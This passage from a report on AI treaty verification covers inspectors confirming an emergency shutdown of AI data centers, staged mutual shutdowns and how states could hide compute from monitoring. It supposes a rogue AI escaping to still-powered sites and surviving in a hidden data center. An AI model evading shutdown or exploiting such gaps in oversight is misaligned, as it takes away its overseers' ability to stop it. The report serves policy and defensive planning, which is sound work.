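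The treaty is meant to prevent the creation of new, more capable models, and existing ones could stay in use. But it would also give the coalition much of what it needs for an emergency shutdown. The coalition would have a list of AI sites and inspectors with physical access to them. It would look for undeclared chips through supply records, intelligence, power monitoring, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which are visits to suspicious sites. Operators would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify, and inspectors would keep checking that those chips stayed off.

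In an emergency, each government could order its own operators to cut the power, so no country would need control over another's grid. Inspectors would then confirm the shutdown. A fall in a site's power use is useful evidence, but too imprecise to be sufficient. A 100 MW data center that still drew 1 MW after a shutdown, supposedly for lights, security and maintenance, could run about 50 B300 servers with their cooling. Inspectors would therefore also have to check the backup supplies and make sure that the racks themselves had no power.

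*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests several ways to support such inspections. Cameras could show that nobody had moved or tampered with the chips. Inspectors could compare a building with its design documents to check for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear sites. Suppliers' records and infrared images could help them find data centers that a state had not declared.

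Neither country would want to switch off first, in case the other kept its AI running and gained an advantage. They could reduce this problem by each shutting down a tenth of their capacity at a time and checking each step. But if each step took two hours, the process would last 20 hours. During that time, a rogue AI could move to sites that still had power, unless both countries had first disconnected all their sites from outside networks.

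Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and working toward the full agreement in stages. An agreement limited to emergencies might be easier to reach, because every government has an interest in stopping an AI that nobody controls. It could begin with an exchange of lists of large AI sites and the private channel that RAND's players wanted.

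### What a state could still hide

The MIRI researchers warn that a government might sign the treaty and still run a secret AI project. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state were hiding computers, nobody could rule out a secret site with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, although 100,000 would be hard to hide. They estimate that a thorough search of public information might leave about a million of the world's AI chips unaccounted for, which sets a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden site.

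The table shows how a data center's appearance changes with its size if its owner makes no special effort to hide it.

| H100 chips or equivalent | Power draw | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual on such a small building |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning |

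The evidence that satellites reliably find only sites above 10 MW is weak. It comes mainly from one public test, in which software examining satellite images missed all four of the smaller data centers in its sample. Intelligence agencies can probably do better, especially if they combine images with informants and purchase records.

Power use will also become a weaker clue as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing a chip can do per watt grows by a factor of 1.6 each year. At that rate, computing that takes 10 MW today would take about 1 MW in five years.

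Governments also have power supplies that no public utility measures. Scher and Thiergart note that the US Navy has at least 100 nuclear reactors, with electrical outputs from tens of megawatts to the low hundreds. They think a state could secretly supply hundreds of megawatts to AI chips, though not easily. They advise governments to keep AI data centers out of sensitive military facilities, which foreign inspectors would find very hard to enter.

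A state might hide a data center from inspectors to protect military secrets. A hidden site with 10,000 H100 chips could run about 600 copies of a model the size of Llama 3 405B. If a rogue AI had already broken into the site, it could survive a joint shutdown there, even after inspectors had confirmed that every declared data center was off. The government that owned the site might be the only one able to find the AI, and would have to decide whether to reveal the site or try to stop the AI alone.
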